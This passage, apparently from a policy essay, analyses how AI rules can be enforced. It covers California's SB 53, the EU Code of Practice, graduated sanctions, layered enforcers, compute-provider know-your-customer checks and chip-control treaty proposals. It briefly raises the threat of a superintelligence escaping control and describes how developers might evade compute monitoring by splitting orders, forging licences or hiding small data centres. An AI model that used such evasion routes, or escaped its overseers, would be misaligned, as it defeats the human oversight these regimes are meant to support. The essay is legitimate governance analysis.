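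Downs and colleagues count this kind of linkage between issues as enforcement, even though no treaty provides for it. By that definition, the Krasnoyarsk case supports their argument. Chayes and Chayes can reply that the United States never seriously considered abandoning the ABM Treaty and kept talking throughout. I think the refusal was necessary and the talks made it easier to give in.

The managerial approach did better with ordinary disputes. Most American complaints about the ABM Treaty concerned "gray" areas, and the two governments settled them by agreeing on what terms such as "testing in ABM mode" meant (*A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, 2000). In December 1988, Reagan reported that the Soviet Union had corrected or was correcting the violations of a newer missile treaty that American officials had raised (Reagan Library, 1988).

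### "Trust but verify" in California

Supporters of California's SB 53 have borrowed "trust, but verify," a Russian proverb Reagan liked to quote during arms talks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, because AI changes so quickly, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use.

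Under the "trust" part, companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the technical expertise, and are asked to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Under the "verify" part, public bodies check the companies' claims. This is close to what Chayes and Chayes recommend for treaties, which is to start with modest duties and reporting, then tighten the rules as everyone learns more. States followed this pattern to protect the ozone layer, agreeing in 1985 only to cooperate on research, in 1987 to halve their use of the main chemicals responsible, and in 1990 to phase them out.

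Singer, Ziosi and colleagues admit that California needs to improve verification. They want better independent evaluation of models, enough information about serious incidents, and preparation for AI systems that automate AI research. Some contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in the result, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

High compliance is harder to interpret under SB 53 than under a treaty, because each developer writes the safety framework it must follow. Anthropic, for example, made its commitments easier to keep when it dropped its promise to pause development. If California's developers all follow their frameworks perfectly, they may be careful or they may have promised very little. To find out, the state would have to compare the frameworks with one another and with what developers did before the law. Singer, Ziosi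 and colleagues are right to treat the amount of detail in a framework as an important choice, since it partly determines how much a developer commits to.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU AI Act imposes general duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, and the voluntary Code of Practice describes concrete steps for meeting them. A company that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the act, while one that doesn't sign has the same duties and must demonstrate compliance some other way.

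*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The code deals with all three of the Chayeses' causes. It reduces ambiguity by spelling out what regulators expect, and it saves smaller companies from inventing their own procedures. Companies also had time to adapt, because their duties began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could investigate or fine them. A Commission official told Soares that even now, the EU's AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

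Unlike Chayes and Chayes, the EU backs the dialogue with a large fine. This may make the help more attractive, since a company has more reason to follow official guidance when misreading the law could cost it 3% of its turnover. But the list of signatories doesn't show whether the code changes what they do, because companies that already tested their models carefully had the least to lose by signing.

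### Where honest mistakes are likely

A developer is more likely to make an honest mistake about whether its safeguards are good enough than about when a report is due. SB 53 and the EU AI Act both refer to adequacy without giving a number. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards before releasing a model, and the EU AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable models.

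Suppose a developer tests its filters and finds that they block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. Its staff may consider this adequate, while a regulator may think one success in a hundred is far too many when an attacker can keep trying. Both could be acting in good faith. The tests may also be out of date within months, as people find new ways around the filters.

SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, through certain kinds of incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. If one team estimates the chance of such harm at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, they might disagree about whether the risk is "material", and there are few past disasters to show which estimate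 is better. SB 53 partly allows for this uncertainty by exempting a developer's good-faith statements about catastrophic risk if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

Treating honest mistakes leniently would also encourage developers to report them. If a regulator waives the fine for mistakes reported promptly, a developer is better off reporting a mistake than hiding it and risking the full penalty.

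A dishonest developer could exploit this leniency, just as the Soviet Union exploited the missing definition of a space-tracking radar. The best protection is to define the rule's terms before anyone has a violation to defend. A regulator could publish examples of safeguards it considers inadequate and update them as tests improve. A developer that then released a model with one of those safeguards would find it much harder to claim it had misunderstood the rule.

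## The case for several enforcers at once

A regulator often can't tell whether a company broke a rule by mistake or on purpose. Punishing every violator antagonizes companies that meant to comply, but offering only help lets cheats take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, advised regulators to try persuasion first and turn to harsher sanctions only when a company doesn't respond. Other writers extended the idea from one regulator using several sanctions to several enforcers acting on the same rule.

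### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the sanctions in a pyramid, with the mildest and most frequent at the bottom. In their example, an inspector first explains what is wrong and asks the company to fix it. If the company doesn't, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then brings criminal charges, then shuts the plant or suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes the licence for good. A company that starts complying at any point gets cooperative treatment again, so it always has a reason to comply.

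This order suits companies with different motives. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, some businesses cared mainly about profit, while others met costly standards in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Many managers sometimes behaved well and sometimes badly. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. He thought 20% of companies would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the government credibly threatened the evaders.

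Enforcers who start gently also get more information. When Braithwaite followed nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia, a member of staff gave them a useful tip on almost every visit. Inspectors who behaved like police learned much less.

The harshest sanctions matter even if the regulator almost never uses them. Suppose a developer makes $50 million by keeping a model on the market without a required safeguard. If the regulator can only fine it $20 million, the developer will pay and keep the other $30 million. But if the regulator is certain to suspend the model next, which would cost the developer $500 million, paying the fine lets the developer put off complying only briefly. Unless that delay is worth more than $20 million, the developer is better off complying as soon as it receives the warning.

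A regulator that has only the harshest sanction is in a weak position. If it can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, it won't do so over a minor offence, and the station knows this. A fine can deter more because the regulator is more likely to impose it. If a suspension would cost the station $500 million and a fine would cost it $20 million, a 1% chance of the suspension has an expected cost of $5 million, while a 50% chance of the fine has an expected cost of $10 million.

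The EU's rules for general-purpose models come closer to a full pyramid than California's SB 53 does. The European Commission can move from dialogue to fines and then to restricting a model's access to the market. The harshest penalty under SB 53 is a fine, so a developer that can easily afford it has little reason to heed a warning.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid for whole industries, in which the state begins with self-regulation and threatens stricter rules if that fails. In one of the middle steps, as in SB 53, each company writes its own rules and the state enforces them. But Ayres and Braithwaite would have a public body approve the rules first, which California doesn't do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, consider similar steps for AI. They expect that self-regulation won't be enough, and discuss a supervisory authority that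 could punish violations, or licences for releasing and perhaps for developing the most capable models.

The pyramid depends on a regulator dealing with a company repeatedly over time. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail with a company that cares only about profit and meets the regulator only once. Frontier developers will deal with regulators many times, but some of their decisions can't be undone. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no later sanction can get them back, so a regulator would have to start near the top of the pyramid for acts like that.

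A lack of punishment doesn't prove that the enforcement pyramid is working. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a group of agencies that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. Companies may have obeyed these agencies because the threat was so credible, or the agencies may have been too close to their industries to act.

### The village detectives of Japan

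Graduated sanctions also exist in places where no government designed them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a forest, a pasture or an irrigation canal, where each member can gain by taking too much. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had enforced their own rules for periods from a century to more than a thousand years. Many economists had expected such communities to ruin the resource unless a government or a private owner took charge.

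One of her cases draws on Margaret McKean's research in three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka. Villagers could cut timber, thatch and fodder on the shared mountain only at set times. Most villages hired "detectives", who patrolled on horseback in pairs and stopped anyone they found on the land at other times. For an occasional offence, a detective might quietly demand cash and sake, which he kept. The village also confiscated the harvest, and the offender had to pay a fine to recover his tools and horse. Fines rose steeply for serious offences and for people who refused to make amends. The village could ostracise the worst offenders and, in extreme cases, banish them.

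One detective in Hirano found thirty people on the closed mountain, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles to support their vegetables because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save their crops. The village still punished them, but it asked for a donation to its school instead of the usual sake.

In all four countries, the fines were rarely more than a small fraction of what an offender could gain. Becker's model would predict widespread cheating, but most people obeyed. In her chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), Ostrom suggested that the first sanction works mainly as information. The offender learns that others are watching, and everyone else learns that cheats get caught. Most people will follow a rule as long as others do, so a small fine for one offender can keep others complying.

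The monitors in these communities either used the resource themselves or answered to those who did. Villagers could dismiss a lazy guard, and they watched the guards as well as one another, so one failure did not lead to widespread cheating. Some rules made monitoring almost effortless. Where farmers took turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer was waiting and would notice if the one before him took too long.

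Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, although she also compared them with failures. According to the chapter in Ingram and Hong's book, Michael Cox later reviewed 33 studies that tested her eight design principles, which include graduated sanctions and accountable monitors, and found 24 of the studies moderately or highly supportive. His review doesn't show how much either of these two principles contributed by itself.

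AI developers resemble the villagers in some ways. There are few of them, an accident at one could discredit them all, and they know better than outsiders what to look for. But the villagers expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, while a developer may expect the race to be over in a few years. The people who would suffer most from an AI disaster are mostly outside the companies, and an auditor chosen by the developer, as the White House accord allows, isn't accountable to those people.

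### Third parties as enforcers

A regulator that cooperates with companies may end up serving them. On his website, Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part. He and Ayres wanted to give citizens' associations this role, and suggested trade unions could help monitor workplaces.

Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky developed the argument in *Smart Regulation* (1998), a book on environmental policy. They pointed out that governments have too few inspectors, while banks, insurers, customers and campaign groups already have influence over companies. Their version of the pyramid has one side each for government, self-regulation by business and third parties, and pressure can increase on any side. If a regulator can't afford to prosecute a polluting factory, for example, a bank might still refuse it a loan for fear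 of the clean-up costs. Governments can encourage this by making companies publish what they emit.

Gunningham and Grabosky warned that some combinations of enforcers work badly, and they did not recommend using every possible one. Third parties also have their own interests. An insurer worries about harms it would have to pay for, and these might not include a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt both it and the developer. Customers may prefer a cheaper model from a less careful company.

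### How much extra enforcers help

Extra enforcers can notice more violations, stand in for an enforcer that fails to act, or add to the total penalty. Each benefit requires a different calculation.

Take detection first. Suppose an inspector notices 30% of violations, and that every violation noticed leads to a penalty. By the rule F ≥ g/p, the penalty must be 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times the gain. Now add an auditor and a channel for whistleblowers, each of which also detects 30% of violations, independently of the others. A violation escapes only if all three miss it, so

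p = 1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 1 − 0.343 ≈ 0.66,

and the penalty needs to be only 1.5 times the gain.

In practice, detectors often fail together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one shared cause blinds all three, perhaps because the developer has kept the crucial test results from everyone who might report them. If each detector still notices 30% of violations overall, it must notice a larger share, q, when the shared cause is absent:

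(1 − 0.3) × q = 0.3, so q = 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43.

The probability that at least one of them notices a violation is then

p = 0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.43)³] ≈ 0.57,

and the penalty must be about 1.8 times the gain. Three detectors are still much better than one, but even a thousand could not notice more than 70% of violations. This is a real danger for AI rules, because regulators, customers and insurers may all rely on the documents that a developer publishes about itself.

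More detectors can't make up for a prosecutor who won't act. Let D be the probability that a violation is detected and r the probability that the prosecutor acts on a detected violation. The probability that a violation is both detected and acted on is then p = r × D, which can never exceed r. If the prosecutor acts on one case in ten and each detector catches 30% of violations, going from one detector to three independent ones raises p from 3% to 6.6%. Even perfect detection would raise it only to 10%. If the prosecutor never acts, p stays at zero. This limit applies to SB 53, because only California's Attorney General can sue for its penalty.

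A second authority that can bring its own cases would help much more. Suppose it acts on half of all detected violations, whatever the first prosecutor does. The probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so p becomes 0.66 × 0.55, or about 36%.

| Arrangement | Probability of a penalty | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, every case prosecuted | 30% | 3.3 |
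| Three independent detectors, every case prosecuted | 66% | 1.5 |
| Three detectors with a shared cause of failure, every case prosecuted | 57% | 1.8 |
| Three independent detectors, prosecutor acts on one case in ten | 6.6% | 15 |
| The same, plus an authority that acts on half of cases | 36% | 2.8 |

Separate sanctions can also add up. If a regulator imposes a fine F₁ with probability p₁ and customers impose a loss F₂ with probability p₂, a company that cares only about its average profit complies when

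p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ ≥ g.

A 30% chance of a $10 million fine is an expected penalty of $3 million. Adding a 20% chance of losing $50 million in contracts raises the expected penalty to $13 million. That total doesn't depend on whether the two sanctions tend to fail together, as long as the probability of each stays the same. Failing together does more harm when one enforcer is supposed to step in if another fails.

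### Objections to layering

Several enforcers may make duplicate demands. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to New York and California under different deadlines. Each extra demand makes complying more expensive, which increases the gain from breaking the rules. Much of this duplication is avoidable, because several enforcers can share one rule. States could, for example, agree on a common form for incident reports and accept one another's audits.

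Conflicting promises are harder to fix. A developer might report a mistake to a regulator that waives fines for honest errors, but keep quiet if a second authority could use the report to sue. The first regulator can offer leniency only if the others agree to honour it.

Enforcers may also wait for one another. Suppose bringing a case costs an authority $1 million, and the authority values a successful case at $2 million no matter who brings it. A single authority would always act. If there are three, each would rather let another pay. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each stays out with a probability q that makes it indifferent between acting and waiting. Acting is worth $1 million. Waiting is worth $2 million unless both of the others stay out too, so

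1 = 2 × (1 − q²), which gives q ≈ 0.71.

The probability that all three stay out is q³, or about 35%, whereas a single authority would never have stayed out.

One solution is to put one authority in charge and let the next take over if the first hasn't acted by a deadline. Another is to reward whoever acts. In this example, any reward above $1 million would make acting better than waiting, whatever the others did. The Japanese detectives had such a reward because they kept the sake.

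The Haifa day-care experiment raises the further worry that formal penalties may weaken people's own reasons for complying. Ayres and Braithwaite agree that constant punishment insults responsible managers and leads companies to organize resistance and search for loopholes, so their regulator begins with persuasion. But Ostrom's work suggests that penalties can also support voluntary compliance by assuring honest people that cheats don't get away with it.

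Both replies depend on restraint, which is harder to maintain when there are many enforcers. If one authority sues over every late report, developers may stop talking openly to the others. Authorities that want the benefits of persuasion therefore need to agree on when each will step in.

### Cloud providers as enforcers

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require these providers to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute. The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules make banks verify who their clients are. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have put a similar duty on operators of computing clusters.

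The provider would not need to see a customer's code or data, because it already counts the hours that each customer uses its chips in order to bill for them. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching the threshold in California's SB 53 would take

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. A customer with 30,000 chips would get there in about 96 days. Egan and Heim, who would have set their first threshold around the compute used for models such as GPT-4, suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80%. In this example, the provider would get the first warning about seven weeks before the customer crossed the threshold.

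Before that happened, the provider would verify the customer's registration, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would also ask what the compute was for, and report to the government any customers that matched a high-risk profile. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off its access. The government could also order a provider to stop serving a customer that had violated the scheme.

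This would improve detection, because billing records don't depend on what a developer chooses to disclose. Cutting off a customer also stops the violation before the customer gains much from it, which a fine can't do. But the scheme would only partly make up for an unwilling prosecutor. A provider can recognize by itself that a customer hasn't proved its identity, but it can't easily tell whether a customer tested its model as promised. Egan and Heim don't want providers to inspect their customers' work, so someone else would have to discover the broken promise.

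Customers might evade the checks by splitting an order among several providers or shell companies, much as bank customers split transactions after banks had to report those above $10,000. Splitting orders is harder with AI because training works best on one large group of closely connected chips. Providers would still need to compare records to catch it, and American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on this and mention a cryptographic technique that could help protect privacy during these comparisons.

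A provider loses money whenever it turns a customer away, so the government would have to enforce the rule against providers too. Egan and Heim point to the Bank Secrecy Act, whose reporting rules American regulators did not enforce from 1972 to 1985. Few banks complied until that year, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting. The penalty was small for a bank, so it may have worked as Ostrom's low fines did, by showing that someone was now watching.

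The biggest gap in the scheme is that some frontier developers own their data centres. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies could monitor their own use of compute, but the developer would then be checking itself. Even a cloud provider may not be neutral, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A government that wanted an independent check on a developer with its own data centres would have to turn to the companies that make and sell the chips.

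## The case for controlling chips instead of punishing violators

An authority that relies on fines and cancelled cloud accounts has to tolerate some violations, because it punishes violators only after they break the rules. Some researchers think that no violation is tolerable with advanced AI. They fear that a company or government could build a superintelligence and lose control of it, after which there might be no court left to impose a penalty. They would rather control chips, so that nobody has the means to break the rules.

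Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a draft treaty based on this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. They write that its creation "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably limited the number of states with nuclear weapons but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring them. Four failures in more than fifty years would be a good record for most rules, but too many for a ban on superintelligence.

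A small calculation shows why deterrence might not be enough. Suppose 20 companies and states are able to build a superintelligence, and the threat of punishment gives each of them a 99% chance of holding back in any given year. These are invented numbers. The probability that at least one goes ahead within ten years is

1 − 0.99^(20 × 10) ≈ 87%.

If only two could do it, the probability would fall to 1 − 0.99^(2 × 10), or about 18%, even though the threat works no better on either of them. Scher and colleagues would still find this far too high, since they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and want nobody to be able to do it.

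This reasoning applies only to violations that can't be undone. Nobody needs to control chips to make a company file its reports on time.

### Why chips

Training a model takes algorithms, data and chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips are physical objects that take up space and draw power. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore consider chips the easiest of the three to control.

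Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced processors. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. TSMC also dominates the final step, joining the memory and processor in one package. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips.

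Inspectors would therefore have few factories to watch, and a country without access to them would struggle to replace them. The United States already relies on this difficulty when it restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan's disputed status complicates a treaty, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

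### What a control regime has to do

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. They start from the principle that anyone with enough computing capacity to break an agreement must be under its control, which gives a regime three tasks.

Chip control has to stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, which Koopmanschap and Barten call preventing escape. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the chips, instruments would measure power use and network traffic, and someone would rerun declared computations to check the declared results. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what a facility was doing, they could cut its power.

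A chip-control regime has to ensure that new chips go only to monitored facilities. Authorities would track each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation. They would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the regime and halt production at any factory they couldn't track.

It also has to detect hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that their owners haven't declared. If new chips were tracked perfectly, authorities would have to do this only once, when the agreement started. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus mainly on preventing escape and less on acquisition and detection.

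They call the compute threshold at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point." As developers learn to train capable models with less compute, an agreement has to lower its threshold to keep covering the same models. A smaller facility is then enough to violate it.

There is no obvious point at which monitoring known chips stops working. If breaking the rules takes fewer chips, inspectors can still watch each one, though at a higher cost. Controlling production should also work for years, since nobody can secretly build a factory for leading-edge chips. If simpler chips eventually became good enough, a secret factory might be possible, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Detecting hidden facilities fails first because it works only while they are large enough to notice.

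### How small a data centre can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on most buildings of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket.

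Smaller sites are also more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW. This figure comes mainly from one test of image-recognition software, which identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. However, the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

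Whether 10 MW is good enough depends on the threshold. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations and the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft. The times are based on 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, close to the figure Scher and colleagues use. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, which is more realistic for higher-precision training, every run would take two and a half times as long.

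| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^24 | Can satellites find it, if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 12 days | 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 116 days | 28 hours | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.2 years | 12 days | Doubtful |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 32 years | 116 days | No |

Four of the eight proposals would limit the size of training runs, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Satellites could do much to enforce a limit of 10^26, because a site too small for them to find would need years to exceed it. They would do little to enforce a limit of 10^24, which a site with 100 chips could exceed in four months. The stricter the limit, the more an agreement depends on sales records, informants and searches by domestic police.

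Sales records are fairly informative about who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organization Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. But investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also doesn't cover how chips are used, and it relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates.

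Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15% of the 20.2 million chips. That percentage seems to be based on a different total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. The 15% figure is also out of date. By September 2026, the sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

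This increase is encouraging, but the researchers were looking for big sites that are hard to miss. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI. They find sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Their success is weak evidence of how easily they could find a site that its owner wanted to keep secret.

### The MIRI draft agreement

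Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to let a new international technical body examine its code and data. It would also need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

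By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit and published the weights of many of them. The draft bans anyone from training these models further with more than 10^23 operations, but it doesn't try to recall them.

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits, since 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24.

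Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, at least until remote monitoring became secure enough to replace in-person inspection. If inspectors couldn't verify what a facility was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

All this assumes that 10^24 operations can't produce a dangerous model, and that becomes less certain every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year. At that rate it falls tenfold in

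ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

A model that needs a site with 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in a little over four, when the site might be too small to spot by satellite. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

Scher and colleagues accept that no tolerable monitoring system could keep working through more than a few years of unrestricted technical progress. They would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, training spread across many sites, better AI chips, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible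 because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

The research ban is the weakest part of the proposal, because it brings back the problem that controlling chips was meant to avoid. Ideas don't come from a handful of factories, so a government would have to discover who had broken the ban, prove it and punish them, and the draft calls for penalties high enough to deter. A discovery can also be as irreversible as a trained model, since it spreads as soon as someone publishes it.

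The draft also depends on timing. In 2025, more than a year ago, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. If models were that capable, inspectors would have to monitor what people used them for, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

### Licences built into chips

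Inspectors might be less necessary if chips stopped working without permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that includes this idea, known as offline licensing. Each chip would count its own operations and shut down or slow drastically when it used up its allowance. Its owner would then need a new licence from a national regulator or treaty body. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, because someone could deliver the licence on a physical device.

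Suppose each licence allows 10^21 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would use it up in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. A developer that wanted to reach 10^26 operations with 30,000 chips would need about 3.3 × 10^21 from each, so it would have to renew every chip's licence three times. The authority could stop the run by refusing to renew the licences at any of these three points.

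Under licensing, the chips stop if the authority does nothing, whereas a violator escapes punishment unless a prosecutor acts. Like cutting off a cloud customer, licensing also works before the developer has gained much.

But the version of chip licensing that could arrive soonest is also the easiest to defeat. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips within a year through a software update, but they warn that a determined owner might tamper with it or forge licences. A sturdier design would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that supervises it, but this would take several years of research. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could also forge licences for every chip in the world.

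A counter on one chip also can't show whether the chip's operations belong to one large run or many small ones, so the authority would still need to know what the chips were doing together.

The MIRI draft also allows remote shutdown, but Scher and colleagues start with inspectors because they don't trust the security of current chips. They also point out that owners could decline to install an update. Licensing is therefore more promising for new chips, which manufacturers could sell with the mechanism built in, than for the millions already in use.

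### Chips already in use

Some critics think it's pointless to search for existing chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the absolute number matters, not the share. If a few thousand chips are enough to train a dangerous model, they are a risk even if they make up a tiny fraction of the world's supply.

Chip ownership is more concentrated than this objection suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An agreement that included these five American companies could cover most existing capacity. The remaining 29% would be much harder to cover, and with a limit of 16 chips per cluster, authorities would have to look for very small holdings.

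### Intrusion and the power of the controller

Inspections could expose trade secrets, personal data and military work. Harack and colleagues call this a tradeoff between transparency and security, because a state that reveals enough to prove it is complying may feel less safe. They judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They propose installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a jointly checked facility that could test a state's claims without revealing the underlying data.

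Under the MIRI draft, members would not wait five years and would depend in the meantime on inspectors with physical access, the arrangement governments are likely to resist most. Scher and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator already stations two inspectors at every commercial power plant. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government, whereas a data centre in Virginia would have to admit Chinese officials. The draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites such as military data centres, though Scher and colleagues concede that other members might find this unfair.

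Whoever ran the controls would also have enormous power. Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council would oversee the technical body and could disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. The United States and China would be its only initial members, though they could admit more later. Each would have a veto, so neither could use the council against the other. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI.

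The vetoes protect only the American and Chinese governments. If both wanted to keep other countries dependent on their AI, they could use the council to do it. The council would also have to approve surprise inspections by consensus, so either government might be able to block an inspection of its own sites. That could make the controls least reliable against the two states most able to build a superintelligence.

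Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest publishing the design of the supervising processor so every country could check it for hidden functions. That would help against sabotage, but not against a licensing authority that refused renewals for political reasons.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave these questions aside because they assess only technical feasibility. They acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may defeat a control regime before any technical limit does, and they don't specify what should happen after someone detects a violation. Scher and colleagues do propose a response for when a state refuses to stop. Their coalition would use diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and then any other means its members had to disrupt the project.

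## The case against relying on sanctions

Critics doubt that sanctions can stop a determined government or company. They warn that penalties discourage useful work, push developers toward countries with weaker rules and protect large companies from small competitors. They also fear that governments will misuse the power to punish.

Steven Koonin, a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, makes part of this case in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. He accepts rules on how companies use AI, for example in hiring or lending. But he objects to restraining the development of more capable models, because he thinks no country can do this alone and no group of countries will do it together.

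### Penalties that hit the wrong target

A legislature that writes penalties for AI has to guess which work is dangerous. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, trace this problem to a 1980 book by David Collingridge, which argues that nobody can predict a technology's effects until people use it widely, and that by then it is hard to control.

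Large fines can deter developers who follow the rules. Suppose a developer expects to earn $20 million from a model for hospitals, but there is a 2% chance that a regulator will wrongly judge its safety tests inadequate. If the fine is $1.2 billion, the European maximum for a company with $40 billion in turnover, that risk has an expected cost of $24 million, and the developer would do better to drop the model even though it has broken no rule. In Becker's model, fines should be larger when violators are hard to catch, but larger fines also deter more lawful work. The problem is worst for vague duties, such as having "adequate" safeguards.

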